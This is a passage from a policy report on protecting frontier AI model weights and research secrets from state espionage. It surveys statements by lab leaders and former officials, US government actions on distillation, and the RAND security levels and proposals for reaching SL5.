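He argued that America's adversaries are very good at espionage, that a model small enough to fit on a thumb drive is "relatively easy" to steal, and that most tech companies were far from working in a way that would make theft harder. He thought that if every company kept its models secret, a few big companies and America's adversaries would probably have the best models, while start-ups, universities and small businesses would go without.

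Zuckerberg was talking about weights, and mostly about the present, but his conclusion assumes that companies will stay careless. He didn't argue that they couldn't improve. If they could, his premises would support spending more on security just as well as giving the models away.

The image of someone stealing weights on a thumb drive is also slightly misleading. A large drive can hold hundreds of gigabytes, enough for some strong models, but a thief still has to get past the lab's controls to copy the weights onto it.

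Zuckerberg also treated theft and publication as nearly equivalent, but a state that steals a model would probably keep it to itself, whereas a published model is available to every criminal as well. Anthropic designed its safeguards largely with those criminals in mind. Zuckerberg's argument has some force for someone who worries mainly about China, but much less for someone who worries about terrorists.

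### Secrets in "a few lines of code", 2025

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, in March 2025 that some algorithmic secrets are worth $100 million and consist of a few lines of code. He was sure that people were trying to steal them and thought they "may be succeeding". AiNews' *Anthropic Warns of Escalating AI Security Risks Across Sectors* wrongly reported this as a warning that whole models could shrink to a few lines of code, which is impossible because the weights take up terabytes.

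An employee can memorise a secret that short, so a lab has to control who learns it by dividing research into compartments and vetting the people in each. Both slow research, because researchers work faster when they can share ideas.

Amodei also acknowledged, with unusual frankness, that thieves might already be succeeding. He gave no evidence of a particular theft, and his words are consistent with a company suspecting thefts it has not found. He was describing the present, and he thought the situation could improve and that the US government should help.

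According to AiNews, Anthropic's advice to the White House that month asked for new security standards for AI infrastructure, classified channels between the labs and the intelligence agencies, and faster security clearances for industry staff. Classified channels could help in a way that more spending by the labs couldn't, because an agency may know that a foreign service is targeting a company before the company notices.

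Some employees had been saying similar things anonymously. Gladstone AI, an American consultancy, reported in its 2024 action plan for the US State Department that many technical staff privately thought security at many frontier labs couldn't withstand a sustained theft campaign by a sophisticated attacker. This assessment was about security at the time and covered all kinds of secrets, including weights. Gladstone didn't give the number of staff or identify them or their labs, so outsiders can't tell whether the view was typical.

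The consultancy's next report, *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), made broader claims. The consultants thought that several foreign powers had probably penetrated the labs, and that China mattered most. They also warned that a national AI project built with existing parts could place Chinese "trojan horses" inside American data centres, and that moving the supply chains to the United States would take years. Although the consultants had spoken to insiders, these are their own judgements and shouldn't count as insider testimony.

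### Jacob Coxon's 90 percent, 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that neither it nor OpenAI was developing AI responsibly. He had spent three years doing research at the two companies, according to Huamani's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left before any of his equity vested and so had nothing to gain from Anthropic's valuation.

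In October he said on the PBD Podcast that he was 90 percent sure there were Chinese spies at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He added that China was able to hack American AI companies and steal their information and technology, according to the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026).

The number is less surprising for a large company than it sounds. If a lab has 5,000 employees, each with an independent 1 in 2,000 chance of working for Chinese intelligence, there is about a 92 percent chance that at least one of them is a spy. If only 50 of those employees can reach the weights, the chance that at least one of the 50 is a spy is only about 2.5 percent.

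I invented these figures, and they make the lab look too secure, because a competent intelligence service would try to recruit exactly those 50 people. But they show how someone could agree with Coxon about spies and still think the weights are fairly safe. His estimate is about people, and is a personal judgement by a researcher who didn't claim to have caught any spies.

His second claim, about China's ability to steal, is more relevant to weights. But "technology" could mean code, research results or weights, and some of these are much harder to steal than others. He is also describing what China can do now, which leaves open whether better security would stop it.

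### How the labs defended themselves in late 2026

By November 2026 the companies were willing to describe some of their precautions against spies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises a Financial Times article, reports that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". In August 2025 OpenAI made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the National Security Agency, sits on its board. The company told the Financial Times that it treats protecting its technology, data and people "as a matter of national importance".

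Anthropic had recruited people from the US intelligence community to watch for risks among its staff. It told the Financial Times that it vets personnel strictly, controls access and monitors for insider threats. The year before, it had set up a national security advisory council whose members include David Cohen, twice a deputy director of the CIA. Meta put its Superintelligence Lab in a building closed to other employees, where even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

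These are sensible steps, and the new staff know how intelligence services recruit people. Physical barriers protect conversations as well as computers, so they also help guard the algorithmic secrets that worried Aschenbrenner and Amodei. But a state could still try hacking from abroad, for example through a zero-day in the software that runs the models. Stopping that would require different defences from hiring a former FBI officer.

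OpenAI and Anthropic told the Financial Times that they take espionage seriously. That is easier to defend than the claim their critics attack, because a lab can take espionage seriously and still lose its weights to a determined state. None of the defenders named here, from Knight in 2024 to the spokespeople in 2026, claimed that a lab could stop China's best effort.

Anthropic was more candid in the documents for its stock market listing. It wrote that people using false identities had sought jobs at the company and that it expected more to try. It also warned that competitors and state-backed actors could pressure employees after they joined. This gives some support to Coxon's concern about people, though fake applications don't show that the company has hired a spy.

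### Where the remarks and the policies part ways

| Speaker | Date | At risk | Now or possible? | Compared with the employer's policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Clinton, Anthropic | Late 2023 | Weights | Present effort | Consistent with it |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly OpenAI | June 2024 | Secrets now, weights later | Very weak now, fixable with government help | Much harsher |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | July 2024 | Weights | Present, with little hope of change | More pessimistic |
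| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | March 2025 | Algorithmic secrets | Present, government could help | Covers a risk outside ASL-3 |
| Jacob Coxon, formerly Anthropic | October 2026 | People and technology | Present | Compatible with ASL-3's exclusions |

OpenAI's formal statements are the hardest to compare with what its staff have said. In October 2023 the company said that it was investing in safeguards against insiders and that it shared the weights of its unreleased models only with Microsoft, its technology partner. That arrangement makes OpenAI's security depend partly on Microsoft's. OpenAI's later Preparedness Framework doesn't rank attackers, so Aschenbrenner's charge that OpenAI couldn't withstand China doesn't contradict any specific promise.

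Meta's policy looks weaker when read alongside Zuckerberg's letter. The framework, published seven months after the letter, left Meta to decide how much protection was practicable for its most dangerous models. If Zuckerberg still believed that secrecy mostly fails, he might set that standard quite low.

Amodei's warning points to a gap in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic could meet ASL-3 in full even if a spy stole a secret worth $100 million. Even if Coxon's estimate is right and one of the spies can get access to the weights, Anthropic could still be keeping every promise it made, because ASL-3 excludes employees with that access.

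## What do former and serving intelligence and White House officials say?

Former intelligence officials have worked for a top-tier state, so they know better than most people at the labs what its services can do when they badly want something. They usually know less about how a particular lab protects its models. Serving officials also know the threat, but they speak for their government, and if one said publicly that a lab couldn't stop China, China would learn that too. That may be why former officials have criticised the labs' defences most sharply, while serving officials have mostly talked about what Chinese companies are doing.

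### Washington's position in 2024

Some warnings that sound official come from outside government. In June 2024 The Washington Times (2024) reported that "U.S. government-backed researchers" had found pitiful security at some top labs. The researchers worked for Gladstone AI, the consultancy that wrote an action plan for the State Department, and had recently met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other labs. They were relaying what insiders thought, not an agency's findings.

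That same month Paul Nakasone joined OpenAI's board. Until earlier that year he had run both the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force. In its announcement OpenAI listed "securing our sensitive model weights" among the things central to its mission, and said he would help protect it from "increasingly sophisticated bad actors", according to ABC News' *OpenAI appoints former top US cyberwarrior Paul Nakasone to its board*. These are the company's words and don't show whether Nakasone himself thought the weights were safe.

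Biden (2024) set out the government's position on 24 October 2024 in *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that foreign states "almost certainly" want to take the results of American AI research and use them for their own national security. He listed four methods that competitors had used: research collaborations, investment schemes, insiders and advanced cyber espionage. A lab's security team can defend against hackers and dishonest employees but has little say over who invests in the company. Biden therefore told the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies, to consider whether a deal would give foreigners access to secrets about building or using powerful AI.

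Those secrets include "critical technical artifacts", which the memorandum describes as things that would "substantially lower the costs of recreating, attaining, or using powerful AI capabilities". Model weights fit this description better than almost anything else, because whoever has them can skip the training.

Biden promised companies government help "as necessary", but his orders on foreign spying all went to government agencies and didn't require labs to reach a particular level of security. Within 90 days, White House staff and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US spy agencies, had to recommend changes to intelligence priorities to help the agencies spot threats to the AI industry better. Within 180 days, the same office had to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and list the most likely ways for foreigners to disrupt or compromise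 them. Both deadlines fell after Biden left office in January 2025, the first by only two days, so it was up to his successor whether the agencies followed through.

The memorandum also made it a national security priority to help highly skilled foreign AI workers come to the United States, with appropriate vetting. In effect, the White House agreed with Matt Knight of OpenAI that these researchers were worth the risk of letting in a spy.

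### Unreleased models, 2025

After the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025, American officials had to reckon with having only a small lead over China in AI. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece published that spring in The Cipher Brief, an outlet for national security professionals, cited estimates that Chinese AI was only 7 to 10 months behind. It argued that unreleased models were the most worth stealing.

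A lab tests a new model before releasing it, and may keep some models purely for its own research. These internal models are likely to be better at hacking, programming and science than anything on sale, so a thief could use them to find new software flaws or speed up its own AI research. By August 2026 Anthropic was describing an internal model somewhat more capable than anything it sold, which supports the writer's focus on internal models.

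The writer was especially worried about "take and transfer", in which Chinese developers would steal a large model and distil it into smaller ones that need fewer chips. US restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to China would otherwise limit how widely China could use a stolen model. The strategy is technically plausible, since DeepSeek has already distilled its own R1 model into smaller versions. It would also be easier than distilling a model without its weights, because the thief could query the model as much as its chips allowed and no lab could cut it off.

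The writer concluded that AI companies "cannot secure these critical assets alone". Chinese hackers had already broken into Microsoft, the State Department and American telephone companies, and private firms lack a government's legal powers and intelligence. This conclusion leaves open whether a lab could succeed with government help.

The writer proposed that officials start by finding out what the labs' internal models can do, because otherwise Chinese hackers might know more about them than American leaders do. The intelligence agencies would look for foreign operations against the labs and warn the labs quickly, in classified briefings if necessary. The NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would write voluntary guidelines for protecting internal models, much as health officials do for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. The writer also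 wanted the president to declare AI and advanced computing a critical infrastructure sector and give one agency the job of supporting it.

Nearly all of this is voluntary for the labs. The main exception is earlier export-control proposals, which would have required companies to secure models they store or train abroad. The writer suggested that the new administration work with industry on similar requirements.

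The argument shows that states have powers that companies lack, but not that briefings and guidelines would make up the difference. A lab warned of a Chinese operation still needs the staff, isolated networks and strict access rules to act on the warning, and it has to pay for those itself.

The government also struggles to protect its own systems. On 4 December 2026 the New York Times reported that US officials suspect China-linked hackers of breaching several agencies' systems, including sensitive networks that the CIA and FBI use, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). The agencies may still know about foreign operations that no company could detect. But if a lab tells a breached agency about its internal models, China has another place to look for the lab's secrets.

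### The distillation advisory, 2026

Serving officials have said much more in public about distillation than about stolen weights. In a 23 April 2026 memo, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that coordinated campaigns "systematically extract capabilities from American AI models", as quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. He said the campaigns let foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

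NSA, CISA and FBI gave much more detail on 8 September in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They say Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out what the company spent on distilled data. They see distillation as the core of these companies' strategy.

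The agencies describe companies that bought access to American models, got round the rules on who may use them, and trained on the answers. This isn't an accusation of weight theft, and the agencies' summary of the case doesn't mention weights. Their three immediate recommendations are that labs spot suspicious customers, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, and share what they learn with other companies. None of these is about guarding weights. Defense One's headline, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), is accurate enough, but a hurried reader could easily take it to mean that China had been caught stealing a model.

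Distillation and weight theft also call for different defences. Distillation uses text that the company sends to customers as its product, and a billion tokens of it is only about four gigabytes, compared with terabytes for a frontier model's weights. Anthropic's limit on how fast data can leave its most sensitive systems would not stop distillation.

The advisory is some evidence that the six companies didn't have the weights of the models they were copying, since a company that had Claude's weights would have little reason to buy so many of Claude's answers. It is almost no evidence about whether the Chinese intelligence services have stolen weights, because they might not share a stolen model with commercial firms. The agencies think the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, which is a much weaker claim than that it ordered them. An agency that knew of a weight theft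 might also keep it out of a public document.

OpenAI and Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distillation earlier in the year. The advisory does not fully confirm those accusations either, because the agencies may have relied partly on the companies' own records.

If the agencies' advice works, it could put the weights in more danger because, as Anthropic pointed out in August, making distillation harder makes theft more attractive by comparison. Labs that follow the advice therefore have a stronger reason to improve the security of their weights as well. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (2026), the cybersecurity writer Tom Uren doubted that the government's earlier plan would worry Chinese labs much. If he is right, they can keep distilling models and have less need to steal weights.

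### Brianna Rosen on what must change

Brianna Rosen, a former official at the White House National Security Council, has studied the security practices of Anthropic and OpenAI. In December 2026 she told the Financial Times that the companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3" and that this is "well below" what a lab needs against a state as capable as China (Mehta, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). The newspaper also reported assessments that put both companies at or just below SL3, which Anthropic disputes.

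Rosen's statement means that even a criminal syndicate or an insider might be able to steal model weights now. For Anthropic, this follows almost directly from its own policy, since ASL-3 does not cover some of the insiders whom SL3 should stop. OpenAI has published no comparable list of exclusions, so outsiders depend more on Rosen's judgement for that company.

"We have been warning about this for years," she said, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). She spoke the same week that the NSA warned, on 2 December, that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to the encryption that protects secret data. American officials said the danger was neither immediate nor widespread, according to the Israeli news report *חשש בארה"ב* (ynet, 2026). But the NSA also says that adversaries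 are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. A state willing to store data for years before it can read it is also likely to be patient about recruiting a lab employee.

The discoveries also give foreign intelligence services a new reason to break into the labs, although they might not need to steal the weights. A mathematical method can be short enough to write down, which would make it more like the algorithmic secrets that worried Dario Amodei than a weights file of several terabytes.

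Rosen wants companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more strictly and give fewer employees access to sensitive information. Isolation makes it much harder for hackers to reach the weights from abroad or send them out. It suits models that a lab uses only for research, but is harder for models that serve customers, which have to receive questions and send back answers. Anthropic doubted in May that isolated networks would be feasible soon, but by October it planned to run some models in them.

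Supply-chain controls cover the companies that make or run a lab's equipment and software. A state may find it easier to tamper with a supplier's product than to break into the lab, and a lab that trusts the product would install it. Checking suppliers is slow, but labs such as Anthropic are quickly adding computers from several providers.

Restricting access gives a foreign intelligence service fewer people to recruit. If every employee were equally likely to be a spy, reducing the number who can reach the weights from 50 to 10 would cut the chance that one of them is a spy by about 80%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the service would concentrate on the remaining ten. Researchers who lost access would have to wait for someone else to run some of their experiments.

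All three measures could slow the development of better models, and whether they are worthwhile depends heavily on how much. Suppose a lab is eight months ahead of China and stricter security slows its research by 20 percent. After a year it has lost 2.4 months of progress. If a theft would erase the whole lead, the security is worthwhile once it cuts the yearly risk of theft by more than 30 percentage points. If it slows research by only 5 percent, a cut of more than 7.5 points is enough. Counting the harm a thief could do with the model would make security more valuable. The calculation also assumes that stolen weights would let China catch up completely, which is probably too pessimistic.

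Rosen also wants the government to do more. She told the newspaper that the companies would benefit from classified threat assessments and from the government's specialised cybersecurity expertise. Of her proposals, this one would probably slow research the least, because briefing a few cleared security staff doesn't interrupt anyone's experiments. Its usefulness depends on how much the agencies will share. A specific warning can reveal how an agency learned of an operation, so agencies have a reason to keep warnings vague, and vague warnings are hard to act on.

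### Anne Neuberger and the case for requirements

Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the NSA, went further than Rosen in the same article, saying the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Faisal reports that she saw a mismatch between how the labs talk about the risks of AI and how much they spend on cybersecurity.

This complaint is reasonable, though the size of the mismatch is hard to judge without a breakdown of what the companies spend on protecting weights. Anthropic's hardening effort in April was not trivial. Still, Neuberger said the labs could do more, so in her view they are well short of what is possible.

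She was a deputy national security adviser when Biden issued his memorandum, which offered companies help against spies but didn't require them to improve their security. Perhaps she changed her mind as the models became more capable, or perhaps she had always wanted requirements and couldn't get them. Former officials can also call for rules more freely because they no longer have to get them through a government.

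A lab that adopted Rosen's measures alone would fall behind its American competitors. If every American lab were required to accept the same delay, the country would still lose some of its lead over China, but each company would have much less reason to resist. Anthropic, one of the labs Rosen criticises, uses the same collective-action argument when it asks governments to act, so their positions on this point are close.

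Nakasone has put more weight on cooperation. At a conference on 2 March 2026 he criticised the Trump administration for labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to Axios' *"Not a supply chain risk:" Ex-NSA, OpenAI board member* (2026). "We need Anthropic. We need OpenAI," he said, adding that all companies building large language models should be "partnering with our government". He warned that singling out one company could undo the Pentagon's decades of work to build trust in Silicon Valley.

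He was talking about that decision, and his remarks don't show what he thinks about weight security. But trust matters for weight security too. A lab that expects the government to punish it may not voluntarily report a suspected spy, and an agency that sees a lab as a risk may not want to share classified intelligence with it. Requirements could make this worse if labs came to expect that any weakness they reported would be used against them.

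By mid-2026 Washington was leaning towards partnership, at least for testing. According to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships*, the government wanted 30 days to examine frontier models before release and was backing a voluntary approach. Examining what a model can do is useful, but it doesn't establish whether anyone could steal the model, and a thief could take an internal model before it is released.

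The two approaches could work together. The government might give classified briefings and expert help only to labs that let inspectors check their security, so companies would get something in return for accepting rules. Rules that required immediate protection against China's best intelligence services would demand something that, by Anthropic's account, no developer can do yet. Rules with dated steps, such as full SL3 first and then isolated networks for the most capable internal models, would be easier to enforce.

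## What do security researchers and think-tank authors say it would take?

A rule with dated steps needs a list of what a lab must build at each step. The best-known list comes from the RAND study that also produced the SL1 to SL5 scale. The team released a short interim report in 2023 and the final report, RAND (2024), in May 2024. Most later authors accept the study's framework, and several contributed to it. They have focused more on how to reach SL5, and how soon, than on whether it is possible.

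### How RAND judged what attackers can do

Nevo and colleagues first listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine groups. Some involve hacking, for instance through software flaws or stolen passwords. Others involve getting into a building, tampering with a supplier's product or recruiting an employee. The team included a method if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully against a real system. Where no public evidence existed, they included a method if several experts testified that it had happened, or if most of those who commented thought it new but likely.

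The experts then estimated how likely each grade of attacker, from OC1 to OC5, was to succeed with each method. A score of 1 meant a chance of up to 20 percent, and 5 meant more than 80 percent. The team shared draft scores, asked for corrections and held workshops where the experts could debate them in person. The final scores aren't strict averages, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers. The team also rejected any claim that a method was infeasible for a group that had already used it.

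The scores rise steeply with the attacker's resources. A criminal syndicate or insider gets the top score on 2 of the 38 methods, a routine operation by a leading state on 9, and a state's top-priority operation on 20. Those 20 include all five methods that work through people or through influence over the company.

The experts were asked about an average tech company with only basic security, and they counted a method as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if it didn't deliver them. So the scores don't mean that China has an 80 percent chance of stealing Claude. They are more useful for working out which defences a lab needs. If a method scores above 1 for some grade of attacker, the matching security level has to include a defence against it. Nine methods score above 1 only for states, though the paper gives the number as eight in one place and about a dozen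 in another. A company that has prepared only for criminals may have no defence against any of these methods.

The experts agreed closely about weaker attackers and about SL1 and SL2, but much less about states. One thought the SL3 defences would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Most experts also commented on only a minority of the methods. The study's estimates are therefore least certain for states, the attackers that matter most here. The authors think their scores may be too low, because states probably have methods that no outside expert knows about.

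### Why SL5 was out of reach in 2024

In their final report, the RAND team wrote, "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible." They added that carrying out all the SL5 measures "will likely require assistance from the national security community". In the summary, they said it wasn't feasible to protect models that interact with the internet against the most capable attackers. They estimated that developing and deploying the missing defences "may take significant time (e.g., five years)", which would mean 2029.

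The authors gave five years as an example ("e.g."), not as a careful forecast. They also doubted that anyone would do the work unless somebody pushed for it.

The proposed measures excluded any that needed novel research or whose feasibility was unknown, but much of the equipment they required didn't exist as a product. The main missing piece was a device that could store a model's weights and use them to answer questions without ever letting them out. Banks and phone makers already use special chips to protect encryption keys this way, but an encryption key is tiny and a frontier model takes up terabytes. Without such a device, a lab could keep its stored weights offline but would still have to expose a working copy to serve customers.

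It is also plausible that labs would need government help, because the SL5 list includes protection equivalent to what the US government requires for Top Secret information, and a private company can't investigate its staff the way a government can.

RAND also named eight urgent measures that the labs hadn't fully put in place, and thought most were feasible within about a year. They included keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access and hiring outside teams to simulate realistic attacks. So in 2024 the labs could do plenty of useful work without waiting for new hardware. Some of it took a long time, and Anthropic was still cutting the number of people with standing access to its weights in spring 2026.

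### What would a lab have to build?

A lab needs all of the main defences at once, because an attacker can target whichever is weakest. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues turned RAND's outline into a draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (March 2026), for the SL5 Task Force. Contributors to this non-profit group include Jason Clinton of Anthropic, OpenAI's security chief Dane Stuckey and Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA.

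The cheapest defence is to keep fewer copies of the weights and let fewer people read them. A forgotten copy on a poorly protected machine makes every other precaution useless. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that no chief executive has 50 employees, each of whom she can be 98 percent sure wouldn't steal the weights. Even with 50 such employees, the chance that none would steal them is only about 36 percent. With ten, it is about 82 percent. These estimates are probably too gloomy, because a willing thief might never get a good opportunity, but they show why it matters how many people have access, even when all of them are trusted.

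The experts RAND consulted disagreed strongly about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought this limit unnecessary or unworkable. The RAND team favoured a compromise in which researchers use the weights through software that doesn't let them copy the file. Most jobs don't require reading the weights directly, so this would remove much of the conflict between security and research.

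Rosen also recommended isolation, which can be partial or complete. At SL4 a lab separates the systems that store its weights, and at SL5 it disconnects them from the outside world, except for the copies that serve customers. In RAND's scoring, a routine state operation would have a 20 to 40 percent chance of reaching into a disconnected network digitally, and a top-priority one 60 to 80 percent. Isolation is therefore a strong defence against ordinary Chinese operations but not enough by itself against the rare top-priority ones.

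Under the draft standard, a lab would do its research, training and internal work on a disconnected network. Within that network, it would keep the weights in smaller "enclaves" that run only approved code. Researchers could then run many of their experiments without access to the weights.

Confidential computing protects the weights while a model is running by keeping them encrypted until they are inside a protected part of the chip. Even the server's owner, who could normally read whatever is in its memory, can't easily read them. This would partly address the worry that a cloud company could spy on a lab that rents its machines. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, although in 2024 it wasn't ready for everyday use.

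Two years later it still fell short of SL5. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor for some of this protection, and that commercial products generally don't claim to resist physical attacks. A state that can get an agent into a data centre might be able to exploit that. Because new chip features take years to develop, the standard recommends that labs start negotiating with chip makers while the chips are still being designed.

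Staff vetting is the hardest defence for a company to copy from government. RAND would have labs occasionally test their employees' integrity and vet their investors at SL4, and supervise everyone who comes near the weights at SL5. The draft standard sorts staff into five tiers. Only the top tier could enter the most sensitive areas unescorted, and even they would need a second person present. The draft standard calls this the strongest version of a security clearance that a private company can manage, and leaves open whether it is strong enough.

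Lisa Thiergart co-leads the task force with Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology. In *Security* (2025), a talk on protecting data centres and weights, she argued that labs couldn't simply adopt the government's system because clearances take too long and labs can't replace their many foreign researchers. She also thought that the extreme compartmentalisation common in secret government programmes would reduce productivity too much. Moving the engineers to remote data centres would fail, she said, because "none of them want to do that".

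A lab also has to guard against tampering with the equipment, services and outside code it uses, a type of attack for which RAND's experts gave routine state operations the top score. At SL4 a lab would check the source code that runs on all its hardware. At SL5 it would use only software and hardware that it had built itself or obtained from an extremely reliable source.

AI companies start from a bad position. Nevo called the software used for machine learning "shockingly insecure" and said the documentation for some of it warns against using it in a secure environment. Much of the physical equipment comes from abroad, and Thiergart thinks there isn't time to move production to the United States, so a lab would have to find other ways to limit the damage a compromised part could do.

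Finally, a lab can limit how much data leaves the systems that hold the weights (a later section covers the arithmetic). At SL4 the limit would be built into the hardware, so a hacker who had taken over the software couldn't switch it off. This is the one defence that might still work after all the others had failed. RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about it. Some considered it extremely useful and nearly free, while others thought it would be ineffective and would badly disrupt normal work. Anthropic has since adopted such a limit, which suggests the second group was too pessimistic about the disruption, at least for looser limits.

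Under the draft standard, a tight limit could make it hard to train one model across several sites, as labs may want to do, because such training constantly moves large amounts of data between them. The authors don't yet know whether any long-distance connection can be made safe from the strongest states. If not, staff might have to carry the data between sites on encrypted drives, perhaps once a day, which the authors accept could make such training infeasible.

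Because any defence may fail, RAND also recommends several independent layers: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If a state could get through any single layer half the time, four independent layers would stop it about 94 percent of the time and eight more than 99 percent. But real layers are rarely independent. If a foreign service recruited an administrator who controlled three of them, she could open all three.

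### From whether to how

In February 2024, three months before the final RAND report, Jeffrey Ladish thought security was one of the most tractable problems in AI safety, because engineers knew how to secure each part of a computer system and labs mainly had to apply that knowledge, with some new research. He was much more worried about incentives. He thought commercial self-interest might get labs to SL3, and a few to SL4, but not to SL5. He guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, so any company that paid for it when its competitors didn't would fall behind.

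Ladish said his figure was a rough guess. Anthropic reported in 2025 that 5.2 percent of its staff worked on security or related jobs. Staff share and budget share are different measures, but the gap is so wide that either Ladish's figure was far too high or Anthropic was spending far less than SL5 requires.

In 2025, Nevo addressed the incentive problem in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. Nevo proposed a national effort lasting two to three years and led by the White House. The US government would work on software, hardware, personnel, buildings and day-to-day security operations at the same time. In quarterly exercises, the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems with the kinds of tools a foreign state would use.

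The most expensive item in the IFP proposal is a highly secure data centre. The government would study whether one was feasible, then build small prototypes that only run trained models. It would then build full-size facilities with private partners, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, much as it owns the national laboratories that contractors run for the Department of Energy.

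The tens of billions would cover the whole facility, and an ordinary data centre of the same size would also be very expensive, so the extra cost of security is smaller. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, notes that American data centre operators were planning to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year. It also argues that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and sometimes the only option. If so, the centres now under construction may determine how secure the labs can be in a few years.

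Nevo wanted labs to have the option of moving to SL5 quickly if their models became important enough, rather than switching immediately. This is a sensible way to avoid slowing research before it's necessary. The SL5 Task Force has the same aim. It says labs should be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Its first draft therefore concentrates on things that take years, such as buildings, chips and trained staff.

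The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to decide in time. A lab that waits until its model is obviously dangerous would leave the model exposed for up to six months, and would have a strong commercial reason to keep waiting.

The task force also found a way round the problem that had made SL5 impossible in 2024, when RAND's team was considering models that serve customers over the internet. The draft standard is mainly for a lab whose AI is close to doing AI research by itself. It argues that such a lab would earn more by using its best model internally than by selling access to it, so disconnecting the model from the internet would cost much less. This is probably true of the very best model for a while. But investors may be impatient, and a company with a large lead would be tempted to sell at least a weaker version, which would need its own protection.

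RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes SL5 facilities that run finished models, using devices that let data flow in only one direction and mathematical proofs that key parts work as intended. The paper argues that such centres "can be implemented today using proven technologies". "Today" refers to the technology, as nobody has a finished building to test and the paper recommends starting on detailed designs and prototypes. This is compatible with RAND's less optimistic position two years earlier because the new centres would have limited connections, fixed software and tight restrictions on who could enter. A lab couldn't run a popular chatbot this way, and the paper recommends the centres for national security, emergency services and trials.

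Someone would also have to make the labs use these defences. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared four ways to do this in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study of security rules in industries such as nuclear power and health care. They rated government-enforced standards highest for security and thought these had the greatest potential to protect labs from states. Making security a condition of federal contracts came second and industry certification third. Voluntary cooperation came last, although it would cost companies the least. The US government has mostly relied on it so far.

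By July 2026 some experts were putting at least as much weight on deterring attacks as on blocking them. For *AI Security Priorities*, more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked priorities for the field. They put a national deterrence strategy first, with clear policies to dissuade other states from stealing or sabotaging AI. Confidential computing came fourth and a tamper-proof module for weights came eighth. Deterrence makes sense because RAND defines attackers partly by how highly they prioritize a target. If Beijing expected a serious response to a theft, it would be less likely to make a lab one of its few top-priority targets, and SL4 might then be enough.

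### Protecting ideas as well as weights

The algorithmic secrets that worried Aschenbrenner and Amodei need their own protection. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extended the RAND framework to these secrets. It listed 44 ways to steal them and defined five security levels to match the five grades of attacker.

They concluded that ideas are considerably harder to protect than weights, because a lab can't keep them all on a few guarded servers. The experts they consulted thought it highly feasible for even amateurs to exploit weaknesses involving people and company procedures, such as an employee saying too much at a conference.

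Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, if a lab kept all of its methods from two years of progress secret, a thief who took them could train an equally good model with an eighth of the chips. That would be especially valuable to China, which has trouble getting advanced chips.

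Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly recommend dividing the research so that few people know all of it. At the lower security levels, this is close to what careful companies already do. At the top two levels, a lab would need isolated buildings and government-style vetting, and would have to restrict its researchers' travel and communications. They think some of this may need government support and years of preparation. They expect protecting research to reduce productivity more than protecting weights would, because the restrictions would affect ordinary conversations and not just access to a file.

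### How far along are the labs, and how long would SL5 take?

| Source | Date | Labs' level at the time | Time to SL5 | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
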